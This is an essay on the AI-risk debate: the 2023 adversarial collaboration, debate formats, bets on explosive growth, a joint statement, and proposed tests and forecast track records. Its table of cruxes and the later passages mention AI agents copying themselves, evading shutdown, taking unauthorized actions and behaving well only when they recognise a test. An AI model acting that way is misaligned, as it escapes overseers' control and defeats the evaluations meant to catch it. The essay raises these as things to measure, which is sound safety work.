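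If the finding occurred, the gap between the two sides would still be 24 percentage points, about the same as without it. Measured as a ratio of odds, however, the gap would shrink from a factor of about 300 to a factor of 33. The 5% figure is small partly because the project measured the gap in percentage points and averaged over the likely case in which the finding doesn't occur.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used several language models to break down the interviews into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, and of those, 106 were pessimistic and 87 were optimistic.

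The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers. On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs had conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides rarely disagree about current facts. On existential risk, they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. Values and definitions mattered more in the dispute over AI and human relationships than in the other disputes, because people argue about whether a bond with a machine counts as a real connection.

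LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun thinks that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation the way a filter blocks spam, and that new techniques spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could, in principle, bear on both questions.

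The study has clear limits. It covers only guests chosen by one host, and its 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could account for many of the pairs. About three quarters of the conclusions in the corpus rely on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models had to supply. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers, but a speaker might not accept a premise that a model invented to make the argument coherent. People can also give causal arguments in an interview when their confidence is based on something else.

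Still, the finding fits the 2023 project and helps explain why no single crux accounted for much of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100. Suppose four more steps lead from there to existential catastrophe, roughly as in Carlsmith's argument. Someone who gives each step 69% arrives at 20%, and someone who gives each step 19% arrives at 0.12%. They disagree moderately on all four steps, and even if they settled one, their odds of catastrophe would still differ by a factor of about 60. Many ordinary disagreements about causes can look like one enormous difference in priors, but they may be easier to work on.

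### People who had already heard the arguments

The choice of participants may explain much of the 2023 result. The organizers picked skeptics who had stayed below 1% in a tournament meant to persuade people. They recruited the concerned group partly from the effective altruism movement, where most people have heard the usual objections, and looked for researchers who could present the case for danger clearly. Such people are good at explaining the disagreement but are poor subjects for testing whether argument can change minds, since most of them had already heard the other side's usual arguments and kept their views.

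Some participants also had more to lose by changing their minds. A safety researcher who decides that the risk is 0.1% may have to rethink a career, while a superforecaster who moves to 20% mostly has to explain the change to peers. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possibility, but they used aliases for everyone in their report, which should have made changing one's mind less embarrassing. The group with more at stake moved further, so these stakes can't be the main explanation for the lack of movement.

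Selection doesn't explain the 2022 result nearly as well. The tournament's superforecasters had qualified through their records on other subjects, and by Alexander's account many participants hadn't heard the arguments about AI extinction before. They were as close to an open-minded audience as this dispute has had, and the experts didn't persuade them either. Too little time may explain that, but it doesn't explain the 2023 result, because those skeptics spent 80 hours on one subject. Weak arguments would explain both results. The obvious test would be to give capable people with no settled view of AI 80 hours on the subject, which neither experiment did.

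## Which rules and formats make such a debate productive?

A debate can be productive even if nobody changes sides. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report that they still disagreed when they finished their joint study. They think such a project succeeds if it produces surprising results, insightful discussion and new testable hypotheses.

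Two people who argue about AI should probably find the question their disagreement depends on, agree on its wording, and say how much each possible answer would change their views. The 2023 project did fairly well by this standard, although its participants hardly changed their forecasts.

### Testing a disagreement together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual academic quarrel, in which one side publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply, and the first replies to that. He developed a set of rules for adversarial collaboration instead, which he revised with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig:

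1. Before writing a critique, propose a joint study. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Design the first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the first study.
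4. Accept that the first study won't settle the matter, and let each side propose one more.
5. Write one article together. If serious disagreements remain, each side adds its own discussion, with a length limit.
6. Let the arbiter control the data and publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly and to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

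Kahneman and Hertwig tried this on a well-known puzzle, with Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman had described to people an outspoken woman called Linda who cared about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was misleading people. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. So the two men asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. These are the average answers:

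| Description | First study: one extra question | Hertwig's follow-up: no extra questions | Kahneman's follow-up: five extra questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The same with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| The same with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not asked |

Hertwig and Kahneman had both expected the wording "who are" to remove the error, but in the first study it didn't. Hertwig suggested dropping the extra question, and the error disappeared with both of his proposed wordings. Kahneman suggested adding more questions and asking people to rank the answers first, and the error came back.

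Each man got the result he wanted from his own follow-up, and they still interpreted the findings differently. But they had learned that the error depends partly on what else people have to judge at the same time, which hadn't been part of their original dispute. They probably wouldn't have learned that by exchanging critiques.

Most of the evidence that adversarial collaboration works in general comes from people who completed a collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 people and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found the collaboration harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to argue at length about methods. Serious conflicts were rare, and some participants credited a neutral coauthor for that. One team found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused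 the contradiction it was trying to explain. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so we can't tell how often the method fails.

One participant said that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider". Kahneman went further in a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, saying "People don't change their minds." His rules make sense even if he was right, because onlookers can change their minds when they see which prediction failed.

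Tetlock and Clark now promote the method through the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock's version is shorter than Kahneman's list but adds a first step, in which opponents describe each other's positions until both feel fairly represented. They then design a test that both consider fair and publish the result together, whoever wins. The added step matters more for AI than for the Linda problem, because people who argue about AI often disagree about what the disagreement is.

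Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so most of Kahneman's rules apply only to parts of this dispute. But his second rule applies to nearly all of it, because a critic and a risk researcher can always write down what they would conclude from a result before they see it. That makes it much harder for either to explain the result away.

### Passing for an opponent

In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011), Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a way to check whether people understand their opponents. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was pretending. A liberal would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan thinks that if people can state a view as well as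 its supporters but still reject it, that is some reason to doubt it. He adds that a fair comparison needs people from the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's theory doesn't reveal much.

Researchers have since tried simpler versions. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own side of a dispute and three for the other side. They showed the reasons to 1,200 others without saying who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of these reasons passed on Covid vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

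People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, although the difference was tiny on Brexit. Brand and colleagues found no sign that people did better if they had spent more time reading about the subject or discussing it with opponents.

Short texts make an Ideological Turing Test too easy to pass. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols, 2024), 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half of them pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the pretenders and did no better than chance. A computer model got about 70% right, so the fake texts differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Anyone can list a party's positions by following the news, or write that "alignment is hard" or that "bottlenecks limit growth" after reading a few articles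 on AI.

The test also fails if the audience knows who is pretending. A libertarian law blogger wrote a liberal argument under his own name and described the reaction in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, which he thought was partly because they knew his politics.

A useful version for AI would therefore be anonymous and include follow-up questions. Someone pretending to be a risk researcher might have to explain why a company wouldn't notice a dangerous system and switch it off. Someone pretending to be an economist might have to say what happens to growth once robots can do skilled manual work. Both would have to know how the other side answers objections, and judging by the Munk debate, even well-known speakers don't always know that.

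Arguing the other side's case may also make people friendlier toward their opponents. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 students argued about divisive policies, either for their own side or for the other. Some only wrote their arguments, while others debated in an anonymous live chat. Students who argued for the other side felt warmer toward their opponents afterwards, but two to six weeks later the effect was detectable only among those who had debated. This is weak evidence that live debate works better, because only 52 students were in the writing group and the researchers didn't assign students to writing or debating at random.

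The students' own opinions also moved toward the position they had argued for. They were assigned sides at random, so the shift can't have happened because that side was right. This is a reason to doubt that the number of people a debate persuades is a good measure of its success.

### Looking for a shared crux

The double crux method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Each person lists claims where being wrong would change their mind about the main question. The two then look for a claim on both lists that only one of them believes. Instead of arguing about the main question, they work on that claim, which is often narrower and easier to check.

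Suppose an economist gives a 5% chance to explosive growth by 2040 and a risk researcher gives it 50%. They ask each other how much would depend on whether robots can cheaply do most skilled manual work by 2035. These are invented answers:

| | Economist | Risk researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that such robots arrive by 2035 | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of explosive growth if they do | 32% | 68% |
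| Chance of explosive growth if they don't | 2% | 8% |
| Overall chance of explosive growth | 5% | 50% |

The researcher and the economist start 45 percentage points apart. If the robots arrive, the gap will be 36 points, and if not, only 6. So robots are a crux for both of them, and most of their disagreement about growth comes from their disagreement about robots. If the economist had said she would stay at 5% even if the robots arrived, because regulation would still hold the economy back, robots would have been a crux only for the researcher, and the two would have needed to look at regulation too.

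The evidence that looking for cruxes helps is mostly anecdotal, and the 2023 project's more elaborate search didn't find a near-term crux that would close much of the gap between the two sides. Still, asking people to put a number on how much the answer to a question would change their view stops them from calling it a crux when it would barely affect them.

### Talking before writing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have tried several formats with people who expect superintelligence soon. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report good experiences with moderated conversations, of which they had done eight to ten in a year. People understand each other more easily when they can respond at once. The conversations take place in private and the participants edit them before publication, so nobody has to be afraid of asking a stupid question.

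Written replies went less well. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied at length to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They decided not to answer him point by point because they thought he mostly talked past them and that they would do the same to him.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of a misunderstanding. They had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made humans perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they didn't think the limits of the human brain were relevant. In conversation, a quick question about what they meant by human ability could have cleared this up.

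The two sides also named different cruxes. For Alexander, much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon, and think it wouldn't produce superintelligence even if it did, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI's design. Asking only whether AI will improve itself would have shown that the two sides disagree, but not what their disagreement depends on.

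Their decision not to reply point by point leaves some of Alexander's objections unanswered. Writing also gives people time to check claims. Titotal couldn't have found the errors in the AI 2027 model in a live conversation. The written debate between Clancy and Besiroglu went well partly because they agreed on what "explosive" meant and each gave a probability. It is probably best to talk until both sides know what they disagree about, and then write.

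Public debates are less promising. According to *On different worldviews*, a blogger's comparison of the two outlooks, one debate between the camps didn't leave enough time to discuss their cruxes. Saying "that's a good point, I hadn't thought of it" may also be riskier in front of supporters than in private. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments in which Americans tended to think less of people who took steps to learn about an opposing view.

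### The joint statement of November 2025

The best example of cooperation so far began at a workshop in July 2025, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants, who included Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the AI 2027 authors, spent two days looking for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near term and were surprised to find none.

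Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who had written for neither side, then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The resulting statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. It also defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

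This table covers the main points:

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next few years | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | When that will be. The AI 2027 authors' medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028, AI may match experts on nearly all existing tests | How much high scores say about real work |
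| Everyday tasks | In 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether fixing this takes five to ten years or much longer |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would cause rapid progress |

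Both sides also support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons or data centers. A legislator could act on most of this without first deciding which side's predictions for 2035 are right.

The statement made more progress than stage debates have, and several differences may explain why. Everyone had to approve the same text, so nobody could win by describing the other side unfairly. Carlini wrote the first draft, so neither side began by defending its own wording. The two sides defined the term most likely to confuse them, and they discussed a period of a few years before turning to the distant future. In the Munk debate, the speakers never agreed on what would count as a threat or how soon it had to arrive.

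Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. Saying that AI "may" still fail to book a flight in 2029 doesn't commit anyone to much. The second point, that strong AGI in the next decade wouldn't be a normal technology, follows almost directly from the definition. The participants were also already willing to work together, so the format might be less productive for LeCun and Yampolskiy.

The statement's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify what would change anyone's mind. A commenter on Asterisk's website asked which evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. The writers said they were still working on measures that could distinguish the two futures. The workshop helps explain why this is harder than finding agreement. If both sides expect the same things to happen for several years, what happens in those years will be little evidence of who is right.

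The economists Daron Acemoglu and Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson have argued publicly about how much AI will raise productivity, with Brynjolfsson expecting much larger gains. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026) that they still agree on many things and that he wishes policymakers could disagree as respectfully. He was pleased that Brynjolfsson also wants companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and he called him the main scholar showing the potential job losses.

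We have only Acemoglu's account of this. The two economists also share a profession and its methods, so they have less to explain to each other than an economist and a risk researcher do. But they show that two people who disagree about the size of an effect can still work out which policies they both want.

### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026, Ben Moll offered to bet against explosive growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill accepted. They negotiated on X for about two days. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a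 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, an economist who usually calls bets a tax on nonsense said that neither side was talking nonsense, though he would side with Moll.

MacAskill's own part of the bet is $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so the odds are 4 to 1. If p is the probability of such a year, his expected gain is

40,000 × p − 10,000 × (1 − p) = 50,000 × p − 10,000

This is zero when p is 20%. Anyone who thinks such a year is more likely than that should prefer MacAskill's side, and anyone who thinks it less likely should prefer Moll's:

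| Probability of a 15% year | Expected gain on MacAskill's side | Expected gain on Moll's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −$9,000 | $9,000 |
| 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 35% | $7,500 | −$7,500 |

If MacAskill puts the probability at 35% and Moll puts it at 2%, both expect to come out well ahead on the bet. People who disagree this much can easily find odds they both like, so when someone with a confident public opinion won't bet at any odds, it suggests they are less confident than they sound.

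Most of the work went into the wording. Moll wanted to measure growth from the economy's previous peak instead of from a year earlier. Suppose a deep recession cuts output per person from 100 to 88, and a year later it has recovered to 101.2. That is 15% growth in a year, but output per person is only 1.2% above its previous peak. Under Moll's clause, it would have to reach 115 to count as 15% growth.

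Each man had spotted a way to lose the bet while being right about the economy. MacAskill wanted the population figure to include only humans. If output rose by 20% and statisticians had started counting AI systems as an extra 10% of the population, output per person would rise by only about 9%, and he would lose even though people had become much richer.

The terms also specify the official data series and which estimate to use in close cases, and leave disputes to a neutral arbiter. The parties don't have to set money aside, so they lose no interest while they wait, but they have to trust one another to pay.

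If MacAskill and Moll care only about the expected payoff, we can infer from their bet that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but not by how much. They could be at 60% and 0.1%, or at 21% and 19%. A series of bets at different odds would narrow this down. If MacAskill turned down an even-money bet, for example, his probability would probably be between 20% and 50%.

Money is also worth less to people in a boom. On a common assumption (γ = 1 in Jones's model), an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If everyone were twice as rich by the time MacAskill's side won, the break-even probability would be 33% instead of 20%. If people were only 15% richer, it would be about 22%. But if MacAskill himself wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so its value would depend on how much such a charity could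 still do in the middle of a boom.

The bet also isn't about catastrophe, which could happen with or without rapid growth. Under its terms, MacAskill's side would win even if a disaster killed 15% of Americans and output somehow stayed the same, because output per person would rise by almost 18%.

*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches at least four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it or less, by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined chance of those two outcomes is about 17%. The bet suits someone who expects AI to change everything but doesn't know whether for better or worse. But because either a boom or a collapse would win Karnofsky the bet, we can learn almost nothing from it about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

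### A bet on extinction

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so they have to get the money first and pay it back with extra if humanity survives. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes such a bet from 2017, on whether AI will end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

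This bet is in effect a loan, as Caplan noticed. Doubling money in 13 years takes interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so he considers it mainly a bet that he couldn't have earned that much elsewhere.

We can infer very little from the bet about how likely either man thinks extinction is. Suppose Yudkowsky had savings that earned 2% a year above inflation. If he spent $100 of them in 2017, he would be about $129 poorer in 2030 if the world survived. With the bet, he would be $200 poorer. In both cases he would lose nothing if the world ended, so spending his savings would have been cheaper however sure he was of doom. He seems to have had another reason to bet. According to the terms, he hoped to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to help save the world.

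In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a similar bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in less than four years, which is interest of at least 19% a year. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow as much as they could and enjoy the time they had left. This may be a fair challenge to someone almost certain of extinction by 2030. But someone who puts the risk at 20% has an 80% chance of having to repay the loan, and would be foolish to borrow that much.

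Bets work best when both sides would survive any outcome, as with questions about economic growth, robots or whether a safety test succeeds. For extinction, asking people for a probability and their reasons is more informative than betting.

### A protocol for an economist and a risk researcher

An economist and a risk researcher who wanted to use the best parts of these methods could proceed like this:

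1. Choose one statement with a date, and define its terms. "AI is dangerous" won't do, but "AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2060" will. If they also disagree about growth, they should treat that as a separate question.
2. Pick a moderator they both trust, and each give the moderator a probability in private.
3. Read three works that the other person has chosen. In the 2023 project, only the skeptics got this kind of preparation.
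4. Take an anonymous ideological Turing test with follow-up questions, judged by people from the other side. Anyone who fails should find out why and try again.
5. Hold several moderated conversations in private, with the right to edit the transcript before anyone publishes it.
6. List possible cruxes. For each one, both people estimate how likely it is and what they would believe about the main statement if it turned out true or false.
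7. For the best crux, agree on a measure, a deadline and an arbiter. The moderator records what each person will conclude from every possible result, especially the unwelcome ones. If the result can settle a bet, they make small bets at several different odds.
8. Have the moderator draft a joint statement, and revise it until both accept it. It should include their probabilities from the start and the end, and each person gets the same number of words to explain what they still disagree about.
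9. Meet again when the deadline arrives, and publish what each of them now believes.

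## What evidence and concessions would narrow the disagreement?

Opponents who agree to meet again at a deadline have to choose what to measure in the meantime. For the dispute about growth, Anton Shenk suggests in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) asking whether AI can learn hard tasks or only easy ones, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. He understates the gap between the forecasts he wants to explain. He compares Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71% with a scenario of 18% growth by the economist Anton Korinek, and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the yearly difference is about 250-fold.

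### Five claims and how to test them

The wider dispute also depends on how AI systems behave, whether people notice when something goes wrong, and how much power a system could gain. The thresholds in this table are rough proposals, and the two sides would have to negotiate them as carefully as Moll and MacAskill negotiated their bet.

| Claim | What to measure | Critics should move if | Risk researchers should move if |
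| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI speeds up AI research | Outside estimates of how much AI multiplies the pace of progress at leading companies, at the end of 2027 | It is 4 times or more. They should expect very capable AI sooner | It is below 2 times. They should expect it later |
| Capability turns into economic output | Average American growth from 2028 to 2030, if AI can do most remote work by 2028 | It is above 4%. They should raise their growth forecasts | It is below 3%. Those who expect explosive growth should lower theirs |
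| Dangerous behavior persists as systems improve | How often new models take serious unauthorized actions in a fixed set of independent tests, from now to the end of 2028 | The rate stays level or rises. They should raise their estimate of the risk | The rate falls by nine tenths. They should lower theirs |
| Institutions catch failures in time | The share of real and staged incidents that developers notice within a day, in 2027 and 2028 | It is below 80%. They should trust oversight less | It is above 99%. They should trust it more |
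| An AI system could gain decisive power | Whether agents in sealed tests can earn money, copy themselves and evade shutdown, and how far the top developer leads, by the end of 2028 | Agents can do all three, or one developer is a year ahead. They should raise their estimate | Agents that can do weeks of other work still fail, and leads stay under three months. They should lower theirs |

The newest evidence on research automation favors the risk researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), with a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

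Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to the estimate.

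It is one estimate for one company, and earlier measurements conflict on whether AI speeds programmers up or slows them down. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. When Anthropic surveyed its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. A new trial inside a company would be better evidence than either.

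A superhuman researcher in 2027 would also be much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 60% chance, a critic gives it 5%, and someone thinks each is equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. That person's confidence in the forecaster should rise from 50% to 92% if it arrives, but fall only to 30% if it doesn't. One missed deadline shouldn't ruin a forecaster's reputation, although three separate misses at those odds would lower that confidence to 7%.

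Shenk judged in May that the skeptics were ahead, though not decisively, on economic output. He cited Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had put AI to use. That figure is probably out of date, and he cares more about whether adoption is spreading from technology and finance to heavily regulated work such as health care. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread job losses, but a 19% employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* describes a Federal Reserve Board study that estimated about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected after three years of ChatGPT. The Yale Budget Lab, however, found no changes in the labor market that it could attribute to AI.

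Pay gaps between occupations could shrink as AI spreads even if AI isn't learning the hard tasks, contrary to what Shenk assumes in one of his tests. Programmers earn more than home health aides, so if AI did only the programmers' work, their pay would fall toward the aides' pay, and the gap would shrink even though Acemoglu was right. A better test would be to watch the pay and employment of nurses, teachers and electricians directly.

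His tests for innovation are more useful. They include patents per dollar of research spending, the time from the start of a project to its first patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. None had clearly improved by May. These measures cover science in general, whereas METR's estimate covers only AI research, so both could be right for several years.

The growth test applies only if AI becomes very capable, because slow growth with mediocre AI would be little evidence of what better AI would do. Growth above 4% would be more than either the typical economist or the typical AI expert in Karger and colleagues' survey expected by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly.

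To check the claim about dangerous behavior, testers would have to give each new generation of models the same tasks. A falling rate of serious misbehavior would be reassuring only if the models couldn't recognize the tests, since a capable system with bad goals would also behave well when it knew it was being tested. If the rate fell by 90% on tasks that looked like ordinary work, Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty would start to look too high. Critics could no longer assume that ordinary engineering will fix the problem if developers tried hard to lower the rate and it stayed the same.

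Companies could test their oversight with drills. A small team would secretly instruct an agent to copy confidential files or rent computers without permission, and time how long the security staff took to notice. Drills only cover tricks that people have thought of, so records of real incidents also matter, particularly whether the developer or the victim noticed first.

Letting an AI try to take over the world would be too dangerous a test, so the table uses two substitutes. The first is the ability to copy itself and evade shutdown, which was also among the best cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The second is the size of the leading developer's advantage. *AI 2027* put the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead at zero to two months. So far, that supports Hanson's view that innovations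 spread too quickly for one project to pull away. But a small lead offers no protection if several companies' systems become uncontrollable at about the same time.

### How the forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
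| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than most people expected, which affected all four results, so a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 is probably fairer.

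Across all the scored questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the experts did worse on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. A superforecaster who assumes that the world changes slowly is using a rule that works for most subjects but worked badly for AI test scores.

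The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. One of the next results will come in 2030, when the organizers check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

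A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a better idea of how well people worried about AI predict its progress. Epoch AI, which analyzed the survey with two other groups, describes 421 mostly junior respondents, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts were very close on two tests of AI ability. They predicted a best score of 40% on a set of very hard math problems and 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research, and the actual scores were 40.7% and 1.13. Their forecast for professional hacking competitions was too low, at 62% compared with an actual result of 82%.

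They did worse on AI's effects in the world, where some forecasts were too low and others too high. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. So accurate short-term forecasts of test scores are not much evidence of whose dates for human-level AI are right.

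The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario early in 2026. It estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
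| Leading company's advantage | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. The forecasters were grading themselves, and they reported 65% even though averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. They chose the lower figure because too many of those predictions were about computing power.

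They graded the claims about alignment more loosely. For example, they had predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would misbehave less wildly in public than in 2023 and 2024. They admit that xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler", may be a counterexample, though it's hard to say because users had prompted some of that behavior. A prediction about how often models would lie on a named test would have been easier to score.

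Their dates have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster progress on METR's tests. But he also cut the length of task that such an AI would have to manage from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. This risks counting the same evidence twice, once when the model does well on the tests and again when he lowers the requirement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on these task lengths had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods.

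Forecasts that change this much within a year should have wide ranges of uncertainty. An official who has to decide whom to believe needs forecasters' track records, and the AI Futures Project has made its own unusually easy to check. Mowshowitz thinks past failures of prediction aren't what matters now, and he is right that they can't show how safe the next model is.

Critics have made fewer predictions that can be checked. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* collects some of Pinker's public remarks on AI from 2019 to 2023. In the last, Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Later models easily overcame such failures. Alexander is an opponent who chose the quotations, and they don't address Pinker's better argument, that any intelligent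 system can learn about the world only as fast as it can observe and experiment. But Pinker should still say that he underestimated the technology.

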